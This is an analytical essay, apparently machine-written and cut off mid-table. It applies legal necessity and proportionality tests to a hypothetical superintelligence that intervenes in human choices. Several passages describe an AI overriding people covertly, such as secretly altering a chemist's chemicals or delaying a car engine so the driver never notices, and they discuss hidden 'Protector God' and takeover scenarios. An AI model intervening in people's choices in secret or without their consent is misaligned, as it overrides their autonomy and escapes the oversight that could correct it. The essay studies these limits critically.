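# Necessity, proportionality and the least restrictive means as limits on a superintelligence that intervenes in human choices

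## The legal tests and the superintelligence they would bind

To prevent harm, governments sometimes restrict what people may do. In most constitutional democracies, a person who objects can ask a court whether the restriction went too far. Courts usually answer with a series of tests called proportionality analysis. They ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it works, whether a milder measure would have worked as well, and whether the benefit justifies the loss of freedom. A government that passes may go ahead, so the tests mostly govern how it intervenes, and only partly whether it may.

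A similar question comes up for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose a benevolent one exists and can step in when somebody is about to cause serious harm. What should limit how it does so? Take a woman who has had five drinks and is walking to her car. The superintelligence could call the police, lock the car, keep the engine from starting for ten minutes until a friend comes downstairs and offers her a lift, or let her drive and steer all other traffic away from her route. Each of these is an intervention, meaning something the superintelligence does, without the person having asked, to change what that person does or the consequences. These interventions differ greatly in how much they restrict her.

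Some threshold has to separate the harms that justify overriding a choice from those that don't. People have long disputed where it lies, but the problem of which means to use arises wherever it is set. This section therefore assumes that someone has already set the threshold and that drunk driving is above it.

### The four steps

*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) sets out the four steps of a fully developed proportionality analysis in the order a court takes them. The analysis begins once a claimant has shown an interference, which in law means an act that limits a protected freedom enough to need justification. A measure that fails any step is unlawful, and the judges need not consider the rest.

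Courts applying a proportionality test first examine the measure's purpose. The measure fails at this stage if the constitution forbids that purpose. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, gives racial discrimination as an example of a forbidden purpose and describes such cases as extremely rare. Grimm is a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which treats any purpose as legitimate unless the constitution rules it out.

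The next test, suitability, requires a measure to advance its aim at least to some degree. The standard example of a failure is a German case from 1980. A hunting law made everyone who wanted a licence pass a shooting examination, including people who applied only for a licence to hunt with falcons. Falconers do not shoot their quarry, because the bird catches it. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the examination did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry, so there was no good reason to limit the falconers' general freedom of action. It held the requirement unconstitutional. The legal philosopher Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, explains the result with Pareto-optimality, an idea from economics: dropping the examination makes the falconers better off and sets back nobody's aims. Most laws pass the suitability test, because even a slight contribution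 to the aim is enough.

A measure fails the necessity test if a milder means would serve the aim equally well. In 1886 the Prussian police ordered a landowner to remove a post from the edge of his property because passers-by might run into it. Prussia's Higher Administrative Court agreed that preventing accidents was the job of the police, but held that the landowner only had to light the post after dark. The least restrictive means is the one that limits freedom least among those that achieve the aim to the required degree. There is dispute over what to do when the milder means works slightly less well. Alexy's economic reading also fits the case, since lighting the post lets the landowner keep it without making the public less safe.

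The last step is proportionality in the narrow sense, which weighs the benefit of a measure against the loss of freedom it causes. Judges, who have so far only compared means with ends, must now consider the intensity of the interference, meaning how severely it limits the freedom, and ask whether the aim is important enough to justify it. Alexy's rule is that the greater the detriment to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He has also turned this rule into a formula.

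Grimm argues for this step with a hypothetical law that lets the police shoot a person dead if nothing else will stop that person from destroying property. The law passes the first three steps because protecting property is a lawful aim, shooting achieves it, and the law applies only when no milder means is available. Only the final weighing of a life against property can reject it. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe a similar case from 1929, in which a hunter came across a trespasser, who ran, and the hunter shot and wounded him. The court in Jena expressly refused to balance the interests. It asked only whether the hunter had a less restrictive way of stopping the man, found that he had none, and held the shooting permissible.

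A benevolent superintelligence would easily pass the early steps. Its aim is legitimate by assumption, since it acts only on harms above the threshold, and an agent that predicts consequences well is unlikely to choose measures that don't serve its aim, such as shooting examinations for falconers. Nearly all the restraint would have to come from the necessity test and the final weighing.

### Prussian police law and its descendants

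The tests began as advice to a ruler. In the late eighteenth century the jurist Carl Gottlieb Svarez taught the Prussian crown prince that the state may demand a sacrifice from an individual only for a weightier good, and that freedom must take priority unless the difference in weight is obvious. His contemporary Günther Heinrich von Berg held that the police power may go no further than its own goals require. "Police" then covered nearly everything the state did to promote welfare, morality and safety. No court could hold the king to these limits. But Svarez also drafted the Prussian code of 1794, which gave the police the task of taking "the necessary measures" for public peace, security and order, and about ninety years later the new administrative court began to annul police orders that went beyond what was necessary. The order to remove the post was one of them. In another case from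 1886, the police had closed a whole shop because its owner distributed brandy without a licence, when they could have just stopped him distributing brandy.

According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, courts in these early decisions mostly compared one means with another and only occasionally weighed burdens against benefits. The phrase "proportionality in the narrow sense" comes from a 1953 dissertation by Rupprecht Krauss, who warned that if necessity were the only test, "a quite negligible public interest could lead to a severe right infringement". By the end of the 1950s, the Federal Constitutional Court was applying the principle of proportionality to statutes as well as police orders. The principle spread from Germany across Europe and to other countries, including Canada, Israel and South Africa.

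The versions differ most in whether they keep the final weighing. Canada's Oakes test, from a 1986 Supreme Court decision, keeps it. As Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes the test, the government's goal must be "pressing and substantial", and the limit on a right must be rationally connected to that goal, impair the right as little as possible, and have effects proportionate to the goal. The European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on private life, religion, expression and association only where they are "necessary in a democratic society". The Strasbourg court takes this to require a pressing social need and a measure proportionate to the aim, so its test also includes a final weighing. Under American strict scrutiny, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it for speech cases, the government must prove that a law is the least speech-restrictive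 means of serving a compelling interest. If it does, the law stands. Judges may do something like balancing when they decide whether the interest is compelling, but they have no separate last step at which they could find the harm to speech too great. The least restrictive alternative in American mental health law also lacks this step. Whoever treats a patient against the patient's will must choose the setting that confines the patient least, such as supervised outpatient care instead of a locked ward. A court weighs liberty against danger earlier, when it decides whether the patient qualifies for compulsory treatment at all.

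A court can also have a final weighing step in its test and rarely rely on it. Grimm found that most Canadian laws that fail do so at the minimal-impairment stage, so the last step rarely decides a case, whereas in Germany the large majority fail at the last step. He attributes this partly to Canadian judges making value judgements early, while they are officially still comparing means. For human governments the difference may not matter much, because a bad law tends to fail at one step or another. It would matter for an agent that always had the mildest means available. Such an agent would satisfy even strict scrutiny, reputedly the harshest standard in American law, whenever its aim was compelling.

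### Imagined superintelligences that hold back

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios for the future of humanity from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. One of them, Gatekeeper, describes an intervener of roughly this kind. People create a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence are everywhere, human-machine cyborgs exist, and technological progress stops for good. In legal terms, the Gatekeeper's goal is a necessity test without a final weighing. The Gatekeeper may well have found the least restrictive means of keeping rivals out, but it has no reason to consider whether keeping them out is worth permanent stagnation.

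Tegmark's Protector God is nearly omniscient and omnipotent, and it maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. An intervention that took away someone's control but left that feeling intact would comply with this limit, whereas a court applying the necessity test would ask how much control the person had actually lost.

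In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a beneficial superintelligence that acts more like a legislator than a guardian. It sets up a world with better rules before "fading into the background, silent as the laws of Nature once were", and disappears when nobody needs it any longer. He describes this as a personal hope, influenced by painful memories of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf, and he believes he must not program it in. He thinks the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, not from the programmers' own philosophies. The economist Robin Hanson, whom he was answering, still objected that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, however superior the process behind its values. Using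 the power more mildly does not answer this objection, because it is about who holds the power.

Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, argue on safety grounds that we should want machines that are ethically better than we are, because people treat each other badly enough that a superintelligence with merely human morals would be dangerous. But we might expect such machines to discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold do not think this is always a loss, and point out that societies have already given up the freedom to keep slaves or to smoke in restaurants. They do worry about a life among "ethical overlords" who restrict our options so skilfully "that we don't notice the fences".

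None of these texts applies the legal tests. Extending those tests to a superintelligence is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is loose in places. Proportionality analysis, as courts now practise it, presupposes a judge whom the government does not control and a measure with some basis in published law. A superintelligence might operate without either, and political theorists in the republican tradition would say that people living under it are dominated, meaning that they are subject to a power to interfere that they do not control, even if it is never used. But the tests are older than the courts that enforce them. When Svarez lectured to the crown prince, he was proposing a rule for a ruler to adopt for his own conduct. Anyone who now wants to say how a superintelligence should restrain itself is in a fairly similar position.

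### The conjecture

Put the necessity test together with an agent of very great ability and a worry suggests itself. The test always points towards the mildest means that works, and the more capable the agent, the milder that means could be. This might end in a world where intervention is cheap, constant and nearly invisible, with every instance of it lawful. The conjecture has three parts:

1. A mild option nearly always exists. For almost any harm above the threshold, a superintelligence could find a means that prevents the harm and barely limits anyone's freedom.
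2. Mildness makes intervention frequent. Once preventing a harm costs almost nothing in freedom, the superintelligence will prevent it nearly every time.
3. Frequent mild intervention goes unnoticed by the people whose choices it changes.

The argument that mild options exist rests largely on what a superintelligence could know. Grimm observes that naming a less intrusive measure is usually easy, but finding out whether it would work as well is much harder, which is one reason German judges leave the legislature some discretion. A superintelligence could find out. It might also have resources to spend, and Grimm notes that when a law imposes a financial burden, a milder means is always available because the state can pay instead. But both points concern ordinary regulation, and neither shows that there is a gentle way to stop a determined person who will use a weapon in ten seconds.

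The final weighing itself seems to imply that a superintelligence with mild means would intervene often. Police forces do not stop every drunk driver, partly because the necessary roadblocks and searches would burden many sober people. If the only burden were one engine starting ten minutes late, the weighing would favour intervening every time. The threshold of harm would be the same, and the additional interventions would all address harms that already exceeded it but that people tolerated because preventing them was too burdensome. A superintelligence might still intervene less often if it counted the combined burden of all its small measures, or had some other reason to leave people alone.

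The woman with the slow engine will probably blame the battery and never notice the intervention. But a mild intervention doesn't have to be secret. A superintelligence could tell her afterwards what it had done, or publish a record of every such case. If it did neither, she wouldn't know she had anything to complain about, and proportionality analysis begins only when somebody brings a complaint.

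## Necessity and the search for a milder means that works

A court applying the necessity test lists the alternatives to the measure under review, discards those that would serve the aim less well, ranks the rest by how intrusive they are, and rejects the measure if a milder one remains. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, divides the test into similar stages and argues that each takes more judgement than this description suggests.

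In symbols, let e(M) be how well a means M serves the aim, and i(M) the intensity with which it limits the freedom in question. Then M is unnecessary if there is some available alternative N with

e(N) ≥ e(M) and i(N) < i(M).

This condition does not depend on how important the aim is, so in principle a court can apply it without weighing freedom against safety. Alexy applies the same Pareto reasoning here as in the falconry case, since switching from M to N does not set back the aim. He adds in a note that the argument assumes the choice affects no other principle or goal, an assumption that is often false.

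His example is a German case about sweets. A 1975 statute banned the sale of foods that people might confuse with chocolate. According to Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, a summary for law students, an association that fought unfair competition used the statute against a Mr O., whose company made Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses largely of puffed rice. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the ban was unnecessary because a duty to label the sweets would protect buyers "in an equally effective but less incisive way".

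As Bilchitz points out, this can't be quite right. A ban prevents every mistaken purchase, while a label helps only the people who read it. Alexy asks only that the two means be "broadly speaking, equally suitable", so a lot depends on how much difference in effectiveness that phrase allows.

### Five ways to prevent a fire

Suppose an amateur chemist in a block of flats might start a fatal fire. A superintelligence could seize the chemicals, require the chemist to hold a licence and admit inspectors, install an automatic extinguisher over the workbench, give advice, or secretly alter the chemicals so that they no longer burn. The figures in the table below are invented. The intensity ratings, which show how restrictive each option is, are also assumed, although measuring restrictiveness raises its own problems.

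| Means | Fatal fires prevented | Intensity | At least as effective as seizure? | Within five points of seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 99% | serious | – | – |
| Licensing and inspection | 95% | moderate | no | yes |
| Automatic extinguisher | 95% | light | no | yes |
| Advice | 40% | light | no | no |
| Secretly altering the chemicals | 99% | felt by nobody | yes | yes |

Suppose the superintelligence chooses seizure. If "equally effective" is read strictly, an alternative has to prevent at least 99% of the fires. Licensing, the extinguisher and advice all prevent fewer, which leaves only the secret alteration, the one means the chemist wouldn't know about. If the intensity of an interference depends on what the chemist feels, the alteration is milder than seizure, and the strict test rejects seizure in favour of secretly tampering with the chemist's property. If secrecy itself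 counts as a serious interference, the alteration no longer qualifies as milder, and seizure passes the test.

The strict reading can also treat a cautious intervener worse than a heavy-handed one. If the superintelligence had chosen licensing, it would have failed the test even with the secret option set aside, because the extinguisher prevents just as many fires and is less of a burden on the chemist. It passes with the harsher measure because of that measure's four extra percentage points.

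With a tolerance of five points, licensing and the extinguisher count as effective enough again, and seizure fails because the extinguisher is the mildest of the open means. With a tolerance of three points, seizure would pass again, because the extinguisher is four points less effective. No level of tolerance rules out the secret alteration, which works as well as seizure and which the chemist feels even less than the extinguisher. The four-point difference isn't obviously small, because the extinguisher prevents about 96% as many fires as seizure but lets through five times as many.

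### How much effectiveness to give up

Bilchitz thinks the strict test is both too hard and too easy on governments. It is too hard because any slightly milder alternative that works equally well defeats a law. He cites the American judge Harry Blackmun, who wrote that a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of something a little less drastic in almost any situation. The test is also too easy because even a small loss of effectiveness rules out an alternative. Courts can then read "equally effective" strictly when they want to save a measure and loosely when they want to strike it down.

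Bilchitz prefers a formula from a 2009 Canadian case, under which an alternative counts if it achieves the government's objective "in a real and substantial manner". In that case, members of a Hutterite colony objected on religious grounds to having their photographs on driving licences. They lost even under this more generous formula, because the majority thought licences without photographs would seriously weaken protection against identity fraud.

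In a 2004 case about the barrier between Israelis and Palestinians, Israel's Supreme Court counted a milder alternative at the necessity stage only if it worked equally well. Other routes would have done less harm to Palestinian villagers, but the judges accepted the army's view that those routes gave less security, so the army's route passed the necessity test. It then failed the final weighing of harm against benefit. Bilchitz would have rejected it at the necessity stage. The villagers would have won under either approach, but under a test without a final weighing, such as American strict scrutiny, an alternative that works slightly less well can count only at the necessity stage.

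The German court has recently moved towards the Israeli approach. A statute that took effect in 2022 required a vet's prescription before anyone could treat pets with homeopathic remedies made for humans. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Prescription requirement for the use of human non-prescription homeopathic remedies in animals* (2022) explains that the rule was suitable and necessary but still disproportionate. The rule put animal healers practically out of business to reduce a risk that was already low, and the legislature could have lowered that risk further by making healers prove some knowledge of veterinary medicine.

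Borowski (2025), in *La ponderación de los medios alternativos*, agrees that such alternatives should count but doubts that they belong in the last step, which traditionally covers only one measure. When the judges considered the proof of knowledge, they had to compare how much freedom the milder rule would save with how much protection it would give up. Borowski proposes a separate stage for this comparison and suggests that the puffed-rice case was an instance of it. He concedes that the new stage would rarely change a result, because a small difference between two measures tends to fall within the discretion that legislatures have where the facts are uncertain. A superintelligence that knew how well each measure would work could not claim the same discretion, and would have to weigh the freedom saved against the protection lost.

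Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) illustrates this trade-off with a defender who can either shoot an attacker dead or disarm her, which would only break a rib. Shooting has a 0.9 chance of saving his life and disarming has a 0.85 chance. If a milder option has to work at least as well, he may kill her to improve his chance of survival by 0.05. If it only needs some chance of working, he would have to try disarming her even if that had a 0.1 chance of saving him. Requiring "similar" effectiveness moves the problem to the cutoff for what counts as similar, as the tolerance did for the chemist.

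Under Lazar's own test, which has no threshold, a defender must compare his planned action with each less harmful option and ask whether the extra reduction in risk justifies the extra harm. In the symbols above, the defender weighs e(M) − e(N) against i(M) − i(N). Lazar judges this by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position, and counts harm to bystanders more heavily than harm to the attacker. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, takes a similar view of war, treating necessity as a comparative version of proportionality because diplomacy and other alternatives to war often fail to achieve all the same goods.

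Under Lazar's test, unlike the strict test, the size of the danger matters in the chemist's case. Suppose there are 10,000 such chemists, of whom one in a hundred would otherwise start a fatal fire. Extinguishers would leave 5 of the 100 fires and seizure would leave 1. Seizing everyone's chemicals therefore prevents four more fires than extinguishers would, or one for every 2,500 seizures. If half of the chemists would start a fire, seizure prevents 200 more, or one for every 50 seizures. The right question seems to be how many seizures are justified to prevent one fatal fire, though people will disagree about the answer.

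Lazar's test also counts doing nothing as an alternative. Any harm that passes must therefore be justified compared with no harm at all, so it is proportionate too, except in unusual cases where every available option is disproportionate. A superintelligence that followed this test would hardly need to weigh proportionality separately at the end. But a judge could apply the Pareto version without deciding how much freedom is worth how much safety, and Lazar's test gives up that advantage.

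### Who bears the cost of the milder means

The extinguisher costs money, and its pipes may have to run through a neighbour's kitchen. Bilchitz reports that Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, requires the alternative to match the law in every respect except that it limits the right less. Barak does not count an alternative as equally effective if it costs the state more, and he thinks judges should consider it only in the final weighing. Seizure would therefore pass his necessity test even if an extinguisher prevented 99% of fires, as long as the extinguisher cost the state more.

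This makes it easy for a government to claim that it lacks the resources. Bilchitz contrasts it with a 1995 South African case on whipping juvenile offenders, in which the state argued that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The Constitutional Court agreed that practical limits mattered, but said that the state should find the resources, and pointed to community service and correctional supervision as alternatives. Bilchitz wants judges to examine such claims instead of deferring to them. Almost no law would pass the necessity test if "possible" covered everything physically possible, but minorities would have little protection if it covered only what the majority would tolerate.

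Borowski illustrates the problem with two German cases. In 1971 importers of mineral oil challenged a duty to keep reserves, arguing that the state could store the oil itself or spread the duty over all oil traders. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that state storage would be less effective, which Borowski finds hardly convincing, and left the legislature to decide whether to spread the duty over all traders. In the 1980s the court upheld a ban on hiring out workers to the building industry, which the legislature had imposed because of widespread illegal employment. More inspectors could obviously have been as effective as a ban, but the court allowed the legislature to regard the expense as unacceptable.

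In Borowski's view, the second decision requires balancing the burden the ban places on the firms against the combined burden of milder regulation and higher public spending. For such cases, the legal scholar Rainer Dechsling borrowed the Kaldor-Hicks criterion from economics. Under this criterion, the alternative counts as milder if those who gain freedom gain enough that they could compensate whoever bears the new cost, whether or not they actually do.

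A superintelligence with great resources could rarely reject a milder means because it costs too much, but burdens on other people would be a more lasting problem. If it lets the woman who has had five drinks drive home and steers all other traffic away from her route, it doesn't restrict her at all, but it delays perhaps hundreds of strangers. This option would rank first under a necessity test based only on her freedom.

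### "Less" or "least" restrictive

Lawyers use the phrases "less restrictive means" and "least restrictive means" almost interchangeably. If a measure fails whenever a milder one would work as well, its replacement can fail for the same reason, so only the mildest effective measure is safe from this objection. Borowski accepts this. Alexy plays the requirement down as a mere ban on unnecessary sacrifices of rights, but Bilchitz replies that such a ban, applied consistently, leaves the legislature very little choice. The two phrases differ in effect only if the search for alternatives stops early, for instance when judges consider only the alternatives put to them. The burden of proof determines who must propose those alternatives.

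Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, find that legal philosophers are far from agreeing on the requirement. They also argue, according to a summary by their research group LSTS, that EU data protection law contains both versions. A company that processes personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests" must show that no less intrusive means would do, while the separate duty to minimise data requires the least intrusive means. In a checklist for new legislation, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2017) tells lawmakers to choose an option that is "effective and least intrusive".

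The European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent about whether authorities must use the least restrictive means. In 2012 it upheld a Swiss city's refusal to let the Raëlian movement, which believes that extraterrestrials created life on Earth, put up posters. Yet it also said in that case that authorities must choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice" to rights (quoted in Lavrysen, 2018).

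A year later, in Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom, the judges took almost the opposite line. An animal rights group wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates, but Britain banned political advertising on television and radio. The group argued that a narrower ban would have been enough. By nine votes to eight, the judges held that the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its margin of appreciation, the discretion they leave to national authorities, and not whether it should have adopted less restrictive rules. They accepted that exceptions for particular groups would be open to abuse, since rich interests could set up campaigning bodies to advertise for them.

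The approach can vary even within one judgment. In a ruling on a police search of a Luxembourg newspaper, the judges relied heavily on the existence of less intrusive means when they discussed the right to private life and the home, but did not mention them when they discussed freedom of expression (Strasbourg Observers blog, 2013).

Lavrysen, who had earlier surveyed the case law with Eva Brems, distinguishes a duty to adopt the milder means from a duty to consider it. The judges often state the first and apply the second. In a 2018 case, a Turkish governor had ordered that people killed by the security forces be buried at night, without their parents present. The judges said that such a measure is allowed only if no less damaging one is possible, but they faulted the authorities mainly for not having considered any, such as a short delay or a small family funeral. Judge Lemmens agreed with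 the result but objected to the principle as stated. He wrote that, taken literally, it would leave national authorities only one lawful option, when they ought to have a choice among several.

Neither of these softer positions suits a superintelligence very well. A duty to consider alternatives would barely constrain an agent that had considered thousands before it acted. Lemmens defends discretion for national authorities, whose choices voters can reverse, but a superintelligence might not be accountable to any voters.

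So there is a good case for holding a superintelligence to the least restrictive means, but the list of alternatives may have no natural end, partly because it can combine them. If licensing and the extinguisher each let through 5% of fires and failed independently, using both would let through only 0.25%. That would prevent 99.75% of fires, which is more than seizure prevents. Even the strict test would then reject seizure, provided that the two measures together burdened the chemist less. Real failures are seldom so independent, since a chemist who disables the extinguisher may well hide things from inspectors too. A cleverer agent would find better combinations, but it would have to stop searching at some point in order to act before the fire.

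### When technology supplies the milder means

New tools can make a legal restriction unnecessary. In 1998 the US Congress made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors unless they checked visitors' ages, for instance by credit card. In Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union (2004), the Supreme Court kept the statute on hold by five votes to four, because the government had not shown that filtering software would work less well. Parents can install a filter on a child's computer without restricting publishers or making adults identify themselves. The majority thought filters might also protect children better, since they block foreign sites, against which American criminal law is hard to enforce.

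The internet changes quickly and the evidence about filters was already five years old, so the majority also sent the case back for fresh findings. The lower courts again preferred filters, and the statute never took effect. Justice Breyer had objected in dissent that parents could already buy filters, so treating them as the alternative meant comparing the statute with doing nothing, which is always less restrictive.

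Twenty-one years later, the Supreme Court heard a similar dispute in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025). Texas requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The challengers again argued that filters on children's devices would burden adults less. By six votes to three, the justices upheld the law without deciding whether filters would work as well. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because, it reasoned, the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. Under this less demanding test, a law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny and made Texas show that it could not protect children equally well while burdening adults less, though she allowed that Texas might succeed.

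Filters were hardly a harsher means than they had been in 2004. The majority stressed that smartphones had made it much easier for children to find pornography, so technology had also changed the problem. But the main difference was the legal test. A milder tool puts pressure on a government only if somebody holds the government to a test that requires it to look for one. A superintelligence would also need to be held to such a test, however many mild tools it had.

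### Whether necessity depends on who is acting

International trade law ties necessity to ability fairly openly. In 2005 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization heard a complaint by Antigua and Barbuda against American laws that shut out foreign online gambling, which the United States said it needed to protect public morals. The Appellate Body held that an alternative counts only if it is "reasonably available" and preserves the level of protection the country has chosen. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, for example because the country is not capable of it or because it would involve prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties. Two years later, in a dispute over Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body added that a country's capacity to carry out expensive or technologically advanced measures may be relevant. The same ban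 could therefore be necessary in a poor country but not in a rich one.

The laws of war are less settled on this point. They require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and more is feasible for an army with guided bombs. Blum (2011), in *On a Differential Law of War*, asks "whether can implies ought", for instance whether the United States should have to develop and use more precise and more expensive weapons than its enemies. Treaties on trade and climate already require more of countries that can do more. The laws of war formally bind all sides equally, but Blum notes that courts could consider each side's capabilities when applying a uniform standard.

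In *On a Differential Law of War*, a reply to another scholar's article, Heller (2011) concludes that strong states should have to spend more than weak ones on precision weapons. He thinks the duty of precaution is a better basis for this than the ban on disproportionate attacks, because the extent of the duty does not depend on what the commander personally believed. But states that own precision weapons cannot always use them. *Precision Air Warfare* mentions as obstacles bad weather, heavily defended targets, and the smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells that hid targets in the Gulf War of 1990–1991.

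Lazar's work shows how demanding a necessity test would be if it depended on what the agent is able to do. He describes a defender who shoots an attacker dead without knowing that a button hidden under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. On the evidence he had, the killing was necessary. Lazar thinks that almost every real case of defensive killing involved some less lethal option, such as a shot at exactly the right place and angle, that the defender could have used if he had known how. Judging people by all the facts would therefore be "a very short route to pacifism", which is one reason Lazar judges them by their evidence. A superintelligence would know about far more of the less lethal options, so it could almost never justify killing under the same rule that lets a frightened person shoot. It probably could not justify seizing the chemist's supplies either,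 even though a fire service with three inspectors and a van might be able to.

Some people object to holding more capable actors to a stricter rule. Heller himself worries about judges who apply one standard differently to strong and weak parties, since judges are supposed to treat like cases alike. Two chemists who pose the same danger would be treated differently depending on who was watching them. The objection seems answerable for necessity, because everyone must follow the same rule, which is to use the mildest available means that works. The results differ because the available means differ. If a superintelligence could justify a harsh measure by pointing out that the police would have had nothing better, the test would hardly restrain it.

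Blum's doubts about incentives are harder to answer. She finds that stricter duties for strong armies would not reliably protect civilians, because weaker enemies might exploit those duties. Similarly, people who know that a superintelligence must use the gentlest means that works may take more risks, or may threaten something dangerous in the hope that it will accommodate them. An army that must use precision weapons once it owns them also has a reason not to buy them, and a superintelligence under the same kind of rule would have a reason not to look for milder means. The duty would have to include looking for them, as Heller's proposal about military spending does for strong states.

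The standard for everyone else could also weaken. Benjamin Davis, commenting on Blum's summary of her article on the blog Opinio Juris, feared "dilution through the top", in which people come to see the normal standard as a higher one meant only for the strong. If a superintelligence always found the extinguisher, police and fire services might start to leave the search for alternatives to it and go back to seizing things.

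## Measuring how restrictive an intervention is

The necessity test requires a way to rank means by how restrictive they are. In the chemist's case, the ratings "light", "moderate" and "serious" were assumed. Experts can assign finer scores, as the German Surveillance Barometer does for state surveillance, but a score only records a comparison somebody has already made. A superintelligence choosing among thousands of means would need a rule for making such comparisons.

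### Counting the options that remain

The simplest rule is to count the options that an intervention leaves open. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions has to use it:

1. All situations with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

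Suppose the options are a taxi, a bus and a lift from a friend. A taxi alone ranks equal to a bus alone, so adding the lift to both makes {taxi, lift} equal to {bus, lift}. The same reasoning makes all pairs equal. Since {taxi, bus} ranks above {taxi}, adding the lift to both puts the set of all three options above {taxi, lift}, and so above every pair. Repeating these steps ranks sets of any size by the number of options they contain.

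Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive", and the third assumption shows why. The principle treats a taxi alone as offering as much freedom as a red car alone. The third assumption requires the two to stay equal when a blue car is added to each, so {taxi, blue car} must offer as much freedom as {red car, blue car}, although the second set offers hardly more than a choice of paint. An intervener could replace the taxi and the bus with cars in ten colours and claim to have increased everyone's freedom.

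In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu count only "essential" options, meaning those whose removal would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they pool them, find the options that are essential in the pool, and see which set has more of these. This method can discount the second colour of car, but Puppe and Xu show that the resulting ranking can be cyclic. Suppose three interventions would be equally good at keeping the woman who has had five drinks from driving. One leaves her three night buses, another two places to stay, and the third a taxi to her door. Suppose also that the buses add nothing to her freedom once she has a taxi, while a place to stay always adds something. Then the three buses rank above the two places to stay, which rank above the taxi. But the taxi ranks above the buses, because it makes all three of them inessential. Each intervention is therefore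 more restrictive than one of the others, so all three fail the necessity test.

The philosopher Ian Carter gives a different defense of measuring freedom by quantity in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He measures the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person, so describing one action in ten ways doesn't make it count as ten. He also looks at which actions a person can combine, which matters for threats. A driver who faces a fine for driving can still drive or keep her money, but she can't do both.

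A common objection is that a restriction's extent has little to do with its importance. Traffic lights stop millions of people every day, while a ban on worship might affect a few hours a week, yet the ban seems far worse. Carter answers that freedom is valuable partly because people don't know what they will want later, so a measure that counts only the options they value now leaves out some of freedom's value.

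### Asking what the options are worth

Joseph Raz takes the opposite approach in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagines a woman on a small island who is hunted by a fierce animal, so that everything she does is about survival. Raz argues that neither is autonomous, because autonomy requires an adequate range of options that differ in kind and are worth having.

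This explains what is wrong with ten colours of car, but it ranks small interventions poorly, because a woman who can't use her car tonight and a woman whose engine starts ten minutes late both still have an adequate range of options in life. Somebody also has to decide which options are worth having. If the superintelligence decides, and thinks motorcycling is pointless, it can ban motorcycles and count almost no loss of freedom. Its own view of a good life would then influence a test that is supposed to restrain it.

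### Formulas written for machines

AI researchers have mostly looked for measures that avoid such judgements. One is empowerment, which computer scientists introduced in 2005. In symbols,

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the person's action, S is the state of the world that follows, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information that the action gives about that state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person might choose between actions. If each of k actions leads for certain to a different state, E is log₂ k. If they all lead to the same state, E is zero, however many actions there are. So empowerment counts only choices that make a difference.

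Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment depends too much on how one happens to encode the actions. Their own method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI for changing what it could achieve. The AI gets a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing, written ∅:

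Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The method then scales this penalty, multiplies it by a factor λ that sets how cautious the AI is, and subtracts the result from the AI's reward. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent most side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ during operation.

Turner and colleagues also penalise increases in ability, because an AI might otherwise avoid being shut down to preserve its abilities. But their formula measures the AI's own abilities. A superintelligence could lock every car in a city and incur little penalty, since it could unlock them again. To measure intensity, the formula would have to use what the affected person can achieve instead.

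Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do roughly that. They measure a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals g that the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that she would reach g if she wanted to. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes one certain option worth more than two coin tosses, and they suggest ζ = 2. The AI doesn't need to know which goal she really has.

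For example, a woman has three possible goals for the evening: driving home, taking a taxi, or walking to a friend's flat. The probabilities below are invented.

| What happens | Drive | Taxi | Walk | Power in bits, ζ = 2 | Power in bits, ζ = 1 |
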